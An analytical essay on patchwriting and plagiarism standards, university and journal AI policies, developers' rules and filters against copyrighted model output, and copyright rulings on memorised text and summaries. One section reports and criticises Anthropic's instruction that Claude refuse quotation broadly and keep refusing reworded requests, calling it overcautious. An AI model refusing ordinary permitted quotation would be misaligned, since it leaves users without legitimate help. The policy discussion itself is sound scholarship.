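Text-matching software is easiest to defend when it shows students where their own drafts match a source. Jamieson and Howard discuss an example from Cassandra Sachar's 2018 account of teaching with Turnitin. A student's sentence had kept 12 of the source's 39 words, and Turnitin highlighted them. Sachar then taught the student's options for changing the passage, including paraphrase and summary. Jamieson and Howard approve of this use on drafts but worry that the same sentence in a final paper could lead to a charge of plagiarism.

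Students taught with this method rewrite highlighted text, as students did at the eight universities with similarity thresholds. But here a teacher compares the passage with its source and explains what is wrong, whereas a student trying to lower a percentage learns only which words to replace. Sachar's example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether students paraphrase better afterwards.

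## Rules for students and researchers

A teacher who finds a patchwritten sentence in a draft can help the student rewrite it. If the sentence reaches the final paper, the consequences depend on the university's rules. US rules on patchwriting have become much stricter over the past 75 years. Researchers work under different rules.

### How patchwriting became an offence

US textbooks of the mid-twentieth century taught students to quote and summarise but seldom to paraphrase. Jamieson and Howard draw on Jamieson's 2016 history, which found that the model summaries in those textbooks often contained what teachers would now call patchwriting. Later guides, including the Modern Language Association's in 1977, began to print examples of paraphrase, many of which would now count as patchwriting too.

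In 1984, Elizabeth Nuss published a survey in which students and teaching staff ranked 14 violations of academic integrity by seriousness. Both groups ranked "copying a few sentences without footnoting in a paper" 12th. They ranked only padding a bibliography and doing homework with other students when the instructor had forbidden it as less serious. Staff ranked buying a paper second, and students ranked it fourth.

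The people Nuss surveyed did not necessarily think such copying was acceptable, since she had presented it to them as a violation. But her question was about copying sentences without a footnote, which is worse than patchwriting with a citation, and her list did not include cited patchwriting.

By 1991, Hacker's *Bedford Handbook for Writers* classed copying a few sentences as plagiarism even if the student cited the source and rearranged or replaced some of the words. Many integrity policies now list overly close paraphrase as a violation, sometimes as "unintentional plagiarism".

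Jamieson and Howard suspect that administrators wanted lists of offences that left students no excuses. Teaching paraphrase probably contributed too, because once students had to restate a passage in their own words, teachers needed a name for failing to do so. The older line wasn't necessarily better, but defenders of the present one can't claim that teachers have always agreed on it.

### Plagiarism and misuse of sources

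The Council of Writing Program Administrators, the professional body for directors of US college writing programmes, defines plagiarism by intent in its 2003 statement *Defining and Avoiding Plagiarism*. Plagiarism occurs when a writer "deliberately uses someone else's language, ideas, or other original ..." without acknowledging the source. A student who tries to name the source, "even if clumsily", but gets the citation format or the quotation marks wrong has misused the source, not plagiarised.

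The Council blames such mistakes largely on earlier teaching, and advises teachers to have the student rewrite the passage. It accepts penalties as severe as expulsion for plagiarism, but suggests that making the student redo the whole research process may work equally well.

Teachers can't tell intent from a finished paper, so the Council advises them to ask a suspected student for notes, drafts, and an account of how the paper came about. Notes and drafts are weaker evidence than they were in 2003, because a chatbot can now produce them on request.

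Kent State University's *Definition of Plagiarism* repeats the wording of the Council's statement, including its conclusion that the clumsy student "has not plagiarized". New Mexico State University's *Understanding Plagiarism* adapts the same statement but warns of mistakes that readers could take for "intentional or unintentional plagiarism", although the Council's definition excludes unintentional plagiarism. Most of the colleges in the Citation Project likewise treated misuse of sources as a violation.

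Watson (2017), in *Reworking the Policing of Plagiarism*, describes an international graduate student whom a private US university was expelling in 2012 for staying too close to the wording of some sources. She had cited those sources in her thesis, and her supervisor, who read her work regularly, had suspected nothing. Watson heard this from three administrators and never saw the thesis.

At the same university's writing centre, Watson met another international student who had copied every sentence of an eight-page paper from his sources. He had written out passages by hand, cut the sheets into strips and arranged them on his living-room floor until they made the argument he wanted. Then he typed them up, adding transitions and citations and smoothing the grammar. When Watson explained US rules, the student kept asking, "This is wrong?"

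Watson thought the paper synthesised complex ideas well. Because the student cited his sources, under the Council's definition he had misused them rather than plagiarised, but under a strict code he would have plagiarised on every page. Both verdicts leave out the synthesis, which depended on how he chose and arranged the passages. He spent the following months learning to paraphrase and summarise as US universities expect, and told Watson he was glad to do so.

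### Treating patchwriting as bad writing

Jamieson and Howard's 2019 proposal goes further than the Council's distinction by dropping the word "plagiarism" from integrity codes. The codes would cover only acts that nobody commits by accident, such as inventing data, copying in an exam or submitting a bought paper. Teachers would correct patchwriting, missing quotation marks and failure to cite copied material as writing faults.

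They give three main reasons. A single patchwritten passage is poor evidence of a person's character, particularly when the same student paraphrases well elsewhere in the paper. The threat of punishment makes students afraid to write from sources, which makes it harder for them to learn how. And definitions vary so much between institutions that a student who moves can break a rule by doing what was acceptable before. They make an exception when a teacher has evidence from outside the text that the student meant to deceive.

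One could object that this is unfair to the authors whose work students use. The objection is weak when the student cites the source, since the author gets credit, but stronger against the proposal's leniency towards uncited copying. A student essay that only one teacher reads does the author little harm, but some students go on to publish, and Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that misattribution falls hardest on researchers from underrepresented groups.

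In *Reconfiguring the Representation of Plagiarism and Misuse of Sources*, Fink discusses a middle position held by the literary theorist Stanley Fish. Fish sees plagiarism as "a breach of disciplinary decorum, not a breach of the moral universe", but would still penalise it. Academics depend on credit in their work, so a newcomer who ignores the convention should be penalised but not called immoral. Jamieson and Howard could accept much of this, since students can also lose marks for bad writing.

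Another objection is that a hurried student may risk patchwriting if the worst outcome is a lower mark. Jamieson and Howard concede that some students patchwrite to save time and effort. Research by McCabe and Trevino in the 1990s supports the idea that known and enforced penalties reduce cheating. However, studies of honour codes, in which students pledge to be honest, have found less self-reported cheating at colleges that rely on trust than at those that rely on surveillance.

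Neither finding settles the matter for patchwriting, because colleges with honour codes may attract different students and the studies concern cheating in general. A penalty also can't deter people who don't know they are breaking the rule. Nearly half of Roig's undergraduates copied heavily right after he had told them to avoid plagiarism.

The hardest objection to answer is about consistency. If patchwriting is removed from the code, individual teachers will decide how to penalise it, and Pecorari and Shaw's eight teachers agreed on only one passage in five. Students would probably accept such inconsistency more readily in marks than in expulsions. The proposal also treats submitting somebody else's whole text as cheating and copying an extract without citing it as bad writing, which leaves unclear how to treat a student who copies eight pages of a ten-page paper. Most teachers would see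 that much copying as evidence of deceit, but Jamieson and Howard want evidence from outside the text.

### University policies on AI

Jamieson and Howard wrote before students had chatbots. Universities have since had to decide whether using a chatbot's text is more like buying a paper or misusing a source, with little help from their older rules. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Perkins and Roe, which found that the existing integrity language in 142 policies rarely covered generative AI.

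Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, searched for the policies of all 163 UK institutions that can award degrees and found 96 that were publicly available. A keyword count classed 86% of them as mainly educational. Illingworth then read 19 in full, chosen for variety, and judged that eight were mainly about detecting misconduct, five were educational, four were compliance documents written in educational language, and two were balanced. These are one reader's judgements, but they suggest that keyword counts can misrepresent what a policy does.

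Liverpool and Durham treat students very differently. Liverpool's policy warns that a student who refuses to declare AI use may be "attempting to hide the fact that the work is not their own". Durham's policy, like Jamieson and Howard's proposal, separates offences from poor judgement, and it does not use the misconduct process against "unwise or unethical" uses of AI. It also tells students that "your teachers should not demand that you use AI tools". The policy is more than 9,000 words long, partly because it explains the reasons for its rules.

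Liverpool's inference is weak if many honest students also fail to declare. Ansari (2026) concludes in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, from the limited evidence available, that many students don't complete the declarations their universities require.

Ansari also coded 55 policy documents, nearly half of them from the UK, for their position on AI-text detectors:

| Position on detectors | Documents |
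|---|---|
| None stated | 32 |
| Reject them | 16 |
| Treat a result only as an indicator | 5 |
| Require or use them | 1 |
| Rely on preventing AI use instead | 1 |

These counts describe the documents Ansari chose, not universities in general. Nine came from King's College London, and about ten were publishers' or editors' policies for authors. A language model proposed the codes, and only Ansari checked them. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) reports that many US universities combine detection software with review by an academic committee.

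Ansari's case against detectors relies partly on their high error rates, which the best commercial tools have since reduced. Universities still have good reason to be cautious, because detectors can't tell permitted polishing from forbidden ghostwriting. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who use AI felt stressed about being falsely accused. Studiosity, a company that sells student support, paid for the poll.

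Only four of Ansari's documents ban AI by default, and 31 define named categories of use. Stirling, for example, has a five-level scale that runs from prohibition to creative use. So universities have accepted degrees of AI use, after mostly refusing to do the same for patchwriting. But the scales set how much help a student may take from a model, and a student who stays within the permitted level could still hand in a close copy of somebody's article.

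Loughborough's policy has a similar gap. The university asks students to save the AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe what they did and reference the tool. Suppose a chatbot patchwrites Marsh's article on bakeries without naming Marsh. A student who followed all four steps would credit the chatbot but not Marsh.

### The US federal rule on research

Researchers with US federal funding work under a definition of plagiarism that the White House science office settled in 2000. The current version for health research, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Plagiarism*, 2024), defines plagiarism as taking somebody else's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without proper credit. This includes copying sentences and paragraphs "verbatim or nearly verbatim" without attribution, if the copying materially misleads readers about what the author contributed.

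The rule excludes several things:

- limited use of identical or nearly identical phrases to describe a common method;
- self-plagiarism, which means reusing one's own earlier work;
- disputes over authorship or credit, including those between former collaborators.

The exclusion for methods would protect the standard phrasing that text-matching software highlighted in Bonnefon's manuscript. Some commenters on the draft wanted a clearer treatment of self-plagiarism. The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rule, replied in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) that plagiarism requires taking "another person's" work, so it saw no need for further definition. The rule still lets universities enforce stricter standards.

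HHS applied the revised requirements from 1 January 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) advised institutions that they would have to submit their new policies from 30 April 2026.

A finding of misconduct requires more than an act that meets the definition. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that an institution must also find that the act departed significantly from accepted practice in the field, that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that a preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation. HHS defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of plagiarism or of made-up or altered data, so carelessness alone does not qualify.

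Resnik and Hosseini point out that research ethics form a continuum, but that in law an act either is misconduct or isn't. Applying the federal rule still requires judgments of degree about what counts as "nearly verbatim", how much use is "limited" and whether a departure is "significant". An investigator also has to decide whether readers are misled, which can't be determined by counting shared words.

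The table applies the Council's definition, the 2019 proposal and the federal definition to the same passages. The last column is for federally funded health research where the other conditions for misconduct hold.

| Passage | Council of Writing Program Administrators | Jamieson and Howard | Code of Federal Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences, cited but without quotation marks | Misuse of sources | Bad writing | Probably not plagiarism |
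| Patchwriting, cited | Misuse of sources | Bad writing | Probably not plagiarism |
| Several patchwritten paragraphs, uncited | Plagiarism if deliberate | Bad writing, unless other evidence shows deceit | Plagiarism if it materially misleads readers |
| Good paraphrase of an original idea, uncited | Plagiarism if deliberate | Bad writing, unless other evidence shows deceit | Plagiarism |

The federal rule treats cited patchwriting by a professional scientist more leniently than many college codes treat it by a first-year student. Colleges can justify some of that difference because they also need evidence that the student has learned. But that need is a reason to mark the work down rather than to accuse the student of dishonesty.

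The Dutch integrity code treats some careless handling of sources as misconduct unless the plagiarism is minimal. Researchers in training also seem to see plagiarism as less clear-cut than other offences. In *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, a survey about the Dutch code, 88% of respondents classed inventing data as misconduct, but only 62% said the same of failing to credit other people's ideas and text. Nearly all found the rule on credit clear, so the lower figure probably reflects how serious they think the offence is.

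### Journals and AI-written text

Journals have settled on fairly similar rules for text written with AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors set much of the policy. *Navigating the new frontier*, a review for stroke specialists, reports that neither accepts an AI tool as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. Researchers may generally use AI to help with the writing if they follow the journal's policy and disclose the use where required. They remain fully responsible for the paper's accuracy and originality.

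These rules establish who is responsible, but they don't specify how closely AI-written text may follow an earlier paper. Editors judge that by ordinary plagiarism rules and, at some journals and conferences, by similarity thresholds.

*An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* more strictly advises researchers never to paste a model's output into work for the public. They may use it as an example but should rewrite it entirely. Rewriting would reduce copied wording, but it wouldn't restore missing credit. If the output restates Marsh's argument, a researcher who rewrites it moves further from Marsh's words and still doesn't name Marsh. Software would then be even less likely to find the source.

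### When an AI tool takes the idea

Hosseini, who works on research ethics at Northwestern University, and Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, discussed plagiarism in AI-assisted research writing in a May 2026 commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) sets out their proposal. They expect copied wording to matter less, because AI tools rephrase text so easily, and uncredited ideas to remain a serious concern. They want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can commit it by using an AI tool.

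Their paper on made-up citations, published two months earlier, supplies most of the legal argument. It runs in four steps:

1. A researcher commits misconduct by plagiarising recklessly, even without meaning to.
2. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk.
3. Researchers know, or should know, that AI tools sometimes plagiarise.
4. A researcher who uses a tool's output without checking it is therefore reckless, and is liable if it contains plagiarism.

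If that argument is sound, the existing rule already covers many of these cases, and the new wording would mainly remove doubt. Without it, a researcher might argue that nobody can appropriate the ideas of an author they have never heard of. Hosseini accepts that users "may not be aware that the tool has plagiarized", but says they should have done their own background research and reviewed the output carefully.

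It is hard to decide how much checking is enough. Text-matching software can find copied sentences in minutes, but reworded ideas are much harder to find. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts traced methods that Turnitin had missed entirely. Researchers new to a field are also the most likely to rely on a chatbot's account of it and the least likely to recognise somebody else's argument. Since the test is indifference, the fair reading is that a researcher who searched properly and missed the source has not committed misconduct, while one who never looked may have. Institutions would still need to describe what a proper search involves in each field.

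Enforcement may also be difficult because many papers now contain AI-written text. Resnik and Hosseini considered the same objection to punishing made-up citations. They replied that they were not asking institutions to audit old papers, and that penalties should fit the nature and frequency of the offence.

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* extends the principle to systems that carry out research tasks themselves, and would hold the human scientist responsible if such a system plagiarised. The paper considers the objection that universities don't usually hold senior scientists fully responsible for what their students and staff do, but argues that otherwise nobody would be responsible, because a program, unlike a student, can't answer for plagiarism.

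That reply is a good reason to make the scientist correct the paper and credit the earlier author. It is a weaker reason to punish a scientist who checked the work, because the author can regain credit without anyone being found guilty.

Hosseini thinks students should take the same care, but the Council's definition of student plagiarism covers only deliberate use. A student who unknowingly hands in a chatbot's version of Marsh's argument has therefore not plagiarised by that definition, while a federally funded researcher who did the same without checking could face an investigation.

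## Rules for what models may output

A researcher who publishes a chatbot's text is responsible for it, but the chatbot's developer influences what the text can contain. Developers tell their models how to treat protected works, and some run software that blocks long copied passages. Courts have begun to rule on the copies and summaries that users still receive.

### What developers tell their models

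OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the heading "Respect creators and their rights", it requires them to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property while trying to be helpful. Neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch this rule off. The rule is one sentence long, and OpenAI explains it with two examples. In the first, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the themes. In the second, a user asks for help getting past a news site's paywall, and the model refuses but asks what information the user needs.

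That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to this rule.

OpenAI's rule calls for judgement because it sets no word limit and has no category between reciting a work and discussing it. A model that supplied one verse of the song, or restated an article sentence by sentence, would match neither example. The rule also doesn't require models to name their sources. Under a separate rule, models may paraphrase, summarise or translate text that a user pastes in, and should assume that the user has the right to share it. But OpenAI wrote that rule for sensitive material, and it doesn't override the rule on creators, so it remains unclear how closely a model may paraphrase a pasted article.

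Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to care about creators' rights, but treats most analysis, brief quotation and parody as legitimate. The instructions for the Claude apps are much stricter. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, forbids Claude to copy out lyrics, poetry or "passages from books and articles", even in part. The ban covers a single chorus, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and claims to have written. Once Claude has refused, it must keep refusing reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

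The only exception is for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Claude has to rely on its own information about the date, regardless of what the user says. The cutoff is cautious, since by 2026 US copyright had expired on lyrics and poems published before 1931.

Anthropic's rule restricts a category of output that fits poorly with the categories writing teachers use. Teachers accept marked quotation, which was the most common kind of source use in the Citation Project. But Anthropic doesn't define a "passage", so a strict reading would stop Claude from quoting two sentences of an article, even with quotation marks and the writer's name. The exception for old works doesn't cover prose, so the same reading would stop Claude from quoting Darwin. Anthropic lets Claude describe or analyse a work it won't reproduce, but sets no limit on how closely the description may follow the original.

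The same instructions do cover the visual equivalent of rewording. Claude may not draw a known character, because "changing the pose, colors, style, or scene does not make it original". It also may not substitute other elements that still produce the same recognisable image. This is in effect a ban on patchwriting by synonym in drawings. The published instructions contain no equivalent rule for text that would forbid Claude to restate an article clause by clause in new words.

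The timing suggests that Anthropic was thinking about lawsuits rather than plagiarism. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the instructions with those for the previous model, Fable 5, and found that the sections on lyrics and pictures were new. They appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over its use of song lyrics in training, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence.

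Willison also asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text. Claude replied that it had further instructions, including some on web search and citation, that Anthropic does not publish with the core prompt. If so, outsiders can't see how Anthropic tells Claude to credit the pages it fetches.

Strict rules have drawbacks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic underestimates the harm of constant copyright warnings and calls its current methods overkill. Strict rules also make accurate credit harder, because a model that may not quote an article has to restate it, and the reader loses both the author's exact words and the quotation marks around them.

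Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models puts the duty on users, forbidding them to generate content that infringes anyone's rights. Since anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, Meta can't control what instructions or filters they use.

### Filters that block long matches

Instructions can fail, so some developers also check the output with software. A typical filter works in three steps:

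1. The developer indexes the text it wants to protect, broken into runs of a fixed length.
2. While the model writes, or just afterwards, a program looks up each run of the output in the index.
3. If it finds a match, the program withholds the text, stops the answer or makes the model choose a different next word.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and its surrounding code with public code on GitHub, in stretches of about 150 characters, and hides suggestions that match. Google's Gemini API can stop an answer partway and report "recitation" as the reason. Anthropic may add a notice called "ip_reminder" to a conversation when a classifier or some other condition triggers it, but its published instructions don't specify the condition.

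Suppose a developer used a 150-character filter on prose. The filter would block a complete copy of Marsh's invented passage about bakeries, which is 251 characters long. It would miss an exact copy of the middle sentence, which has 119 characters, and the ordinary patchwritten version, whose longest match with Marsh is 17 characters. Lowering the limit to catch the sentence would also block more stock phrases, titles and properly credited quotations.

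A filter that makes the model choose another word can even cause patchwriting. If it forbids any five-word run from Marsh, the model can write "Supermarkets sell cheap bread" but not the next word, "at". The model might continue with "below cost to draw in shoppers", which changes only three words of Marsh's sentence. In the CopyBench tests, this kind of filter hardly affected the copying of events and characters.

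### How copyright treats paraphrase and summary

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the underlying ideas or facts. The US statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" and similar things. Copyright can cover Marsh's sentences about bakeries but not her explanation that cheap supermarket bread drives bakers out of business. It also doesn't cover the methods that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found in model-written research proposals, though it could cover any expression the proposals copied from the earlier papers.

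Copyright protects more than exact wording. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the US judge Learned Hand wrote that protection can't stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". US courts commonly set aside the parts of a work that anyone may use, such as facts, ideas, stock phrases and wording largely dictated by the subject. They then ask whether the copy is substantially similar to what remains.

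A defendant can still argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. No fixed number of words is safe. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted roughly 300 of the about 200,000 words in former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, even though the magazine had named Ford as the author.

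Patchwriting has a close parallel in *Salinger v. Random House* (1987). Ian Hamilton quoted J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters in a biography, then replaced much of the quotation with close paraphrase after Salinger objected. A federal appeals court in New York blocked the book anyway, because the paraphrases still carried Salinger's expression. The court gave heavy weight to the letters being unpublished, and Congress later clarified that this alone doesn't rule out fair use. Even so, developers who train models to reword memorised text can't assume that rewording makes the output lawful.

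In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that storing and printing an 11-word extract from a newspaper article can count as reproduction if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Chen's team also used runs of 11 words to measure copying by language models, but counting runs can't show whether the words in them are creative.

A summary can also infringe copyright, depending on what it takes from the original. In *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), a US appeals court ruled against the publisher of a book that retold the plots of a television series in detail. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the same court found that most of the disputed English abstracts of Japanese business news infringed because they were close to translations. In the *Perlentaucher* case (2010), about abstracts of newspaper book reviews,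 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that writers may normally summarise a review in their own words, but that an abstract built from the reviewer's most distinctive phrases can infringe.

Judges, like teachers, treat closeness to a source as a matter of degree, but they attach different consequences to it. A court may find that a short summary of a novel's plot takes too much of what the novelist invented, even if the summary is in fresh language and a teacher would consider it good practice.

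### Rulings on memorised text

The two best-known US rulings of 2025 on books were mostly about training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. He added that infringing output would have made it a different case. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

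In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Attempts to make Llama recite the authors' books had produced no more than 50 words from any one book. Neither ruling decides what happens when a model gives users long copied passages.

On 11 November 2025, a German court of first instance largely upheld claims against OpenAI over nine well-known German song lyrics. The claims were brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple requests. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the matches to be chance, and concluded that the models must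 have memorised them. Researchers draw the same inference from long matches, but the judges relied on the character of the texts instead of a fixed length.

The court treated memorisation inside the model as a reproduction in its own right. It also held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, liable for infringing output. EU law allows copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), but the court held that this exception did not cover memorisation. A higher court may disagree, as an appeal was pending in April 2026, according to lecture slides by the law professor Achim Förster (2026).

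OpenAI did win on one point. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated songwriters' general personality rights by crediting them with altered versions of their lyrics. A teacher might still object to this false credit as much as to the copying.

On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, whose AI system generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the outputs infringed because listeners could recognise protected elements of the original music in them. GEMA's prompts included the lyrics, title and a style but no instructions on melody or harmony, so the court held that the music must have come from the model.

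GEMA ran the prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song. Suno argued that GEMA had steered the system towards the copies. The court disagreed, holding that repeating a prompt does not by itself determine the output. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects this point to matter on appeal, and the judgment was not final when the firm reported it.

With text too, if a court counts a copy as infringement even though it appears only after many attempts, developers may be liable for output that few ordinary users would ever see.

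### Rulings on summaries

Summaries are harder to judge because they contain few long matches with the source text. In 2025, New York federal judges issued three rulings on summaries at an early stage of the case, when a judge decides only whether a claim is strong enough to continue.

| Case | Output in dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI | Bullet-point summaries of news reports | Claim over the summaries dismissed, because they differed from the reports in style, tone, length and sentence structure |
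| Authors' claims against OpenAI | A summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* | Claim continues, because a jury could find that the summary follows the novel's plot, characters and themes too closely |
| Advance Local Media v. Cohere | Summaries of news articles that publishers said could replace the originals | Claim continues, because the summaries may have taken the articles' expression as well as their facts |

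Judge Sidney Stein made the first two rulings. The difference between them fits the older cases, because news reports consist largely of facts and Martin invented his plot. None of the three rulings decided whether the summaries were fair use.

The New York Times's case against OpenAI, also before a New York judge, may provide a fuller answer. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At the start of November 2026, the two sides were waiting for a decision on motions that could settle major questions without a trial. The US government and others have told the court that training is fair use.

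The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Wikimedia has an interest in how chatbots reuse its pages, but the distinction is sensible because a copy that replaces a visit to the page does more direct harm than one used only to train a model.

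The EU's top court is considering the same practice in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. EU law gives press publishers a two-year right over online use of their articles. The right doesn't cover individual words, "very short extracts" or the facts reported, but the law doesn't define how short an extract must be.

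Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), fetching an article in real time to answer a user can infringe the publisher's right in certain circumstances. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers the copies that Gemini may make while fetching an article separately from whether the answer itself is a reproduction. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

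*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) says the chatbot can infringe by getting past a paywall or by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article. Rijo also describes the second way as tracing an article's phrasing, which is an overlapping but different test, since a thorough summary in fresh language could satisfy a reader without tracing anything. Better paraphrasing would let chatbots avoid liability if the court looks mainly at phrasing, but it wouldn't be enough alone if the court looks mainly at whether the answer replaces the article. The court had yet to rule, and an Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind it.

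### Infringement without plagiarism, and plagiarism without infringement

Suppose Marsh's passage comes from a 900-word article that her newspaper sells to subscribers. Two people ask a chatbot about small-town bakeries. One receives the entire article in quotation marks, with Marsh's name and a link, while the other receives her explanation in new words, with no mention of her.

The first answer credits Marsh fully, so it is not plagiarism, but it can infringe copyright because the reader no longer needs to buy the article. The second takes only her idea, which copyright does not protect, but the Council of Writing Program Administrators would call it plagiarism if a student knowingly handed it in without naming her. The table adds two cases between these extremes and compares all four under plagiarism standards, US copyright law and Anthropic's published instructions.

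| Answer | Plagiarism standards | US copyright | Anthropic's published instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article, quoted and credited | Not plagiarism | Can infringe | Forbidden |
| One sentence, quoted and credited | Not plagiarism | Very unlikely to infringe | Unclear, because "passage" has no definition |
| Whole article patchwritten, credited | Misuse of sources, or plagiarism under stricter codes | Can infringe | Not mentioned |
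| Marsh's explanation in fresh language, uncredited | Plagiarism if deliberate | Does not infringe | Not mentioned |

Developers have good reason to concentrate on the first row because record companies and publishers can sue over it. Marsh could not bring a copyright claim over the last row, so the risk of lawsuits gives developers little reason to make their models name her.

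## Whether standards for student writing work for models

Developers' filters can stop a chatbot from reciting an article but not from restating it clause by clause, a fault that writing teachers call patchwriting. The teachers' graded categories might help address such restatement if people can apply them to a model's text and if the reasons behind them still hold when the writer is a program.

A search found no published study that sorted language models' output into the Citation Project's five categories. The closest research is on paraphrasing tools, which reword text a user pastes in.

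### Paraphrasing tools graded like students

Chanpradit, Samran and colleagues (2024), in *English Paraphrasing Strategies and Levels of Proficiency of an AI-generated QuillBot*, ran 30 abstracts from a journal on second-language writing through two paraphrasing tools. They sorted the results into the four categories that Keck devised for student paraphrases.

| Tool | Near Copy | Minimal Revision | Moderate Revision | Substantial Revision |
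|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuillBot | 0 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Paraphrase Tool | 0 | 7 | 21 | 2 |

The absence of near copies is less reassuring than it looks, because Chanpradit's team seems to have graded abstracts mainly by how many of eight techniques they showed, such as swapping synonyms or changing word order. Keck's bands depend instead on how much traceable wording a paraphrase keeps. One original abstract in the Minimal Revision band included the phrase "highlight the significance of the CLA framework to ERPP scholarship". (CLA is an approach to teaching language, and ERPP is a type of academic English.) QuillBot changed "highlight" to "emphasize" and "significance" to "importance", and kept the other eight words. The original also included a plan to assess the "affordances and limitations" of certain approaches. QuillBot left out the limitations, a change of meaning that neither grading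 method would record.

Ho (2023), in *Free Tools for Paraphrasing*, was harsher, finding that QuillBot mostly substituted synonyms and made few or no structural changes. Anyone who used its text would be patchwriting, even with a citation. ChatGPT did better in that comparison, but when Ho tested it as a tutor, two of its five paraphrases of a 13-word sentence were patchwriting. Ho objected, and ChatGPT supplied five more. Ho accepted them all, though one was a rejected version with "expect" changed to "demand" and a short clause added at the end. A single reader can easily miss such a similarity, which is a good reason to use two coders, as the Citation Project did.

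These studies are small, and the tools are old. They show that teachers can apply their categories to a program's text, but not how current models would score.

### What carries over

The categories suit models partly because the Citation Project had already defined them without reference to the writer. Brian Martin's *Automated plagiarism* (2026) likewise separates copying that a reader can find in a text from copying that depends on who did it. The textual kinds are word-for-word copying, close paraphrase, uncredited ideas, and "secondary-source plagiarism", in which a writer takes references from another paper without consulting those works. Martin thinks chatbots can do all four. Dahlen's team found the reverse of secondary-source plagiarism in students, who cited the intermediary and often left out the person whose idea it was.

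Describing the text separately from the writer also lets an assessor report a fault without deciding who is to blame. Jamieson and Howard's proposal to treat patchwriting as bad writing is controversial when applied to students, because some of them may be cheating. That objection has little force when the writer is a model, although it still applies to a person who hands in the model's text. Jamieson and Howard were writing about students, so applying their proposal to models is an inference.

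Grading copying by degree also gives a developer more information than a yes-or-no test. For example, a developer might train a model to stop repeating its sources and have coders compare 100 passages with the originals before and after training.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked copying | 30 | 2 |
| Patchwriting | 10 | 38 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 60 |

The categories show that 28 passages went from copying to patchwriting and that the model paraphrases no better than before. A test for copied strings would show only a fall from 30 cases to about 2, which would look like a great success. The published tests of ParaPO, which trains models to reword memorised passages, can't rule out a result like this.

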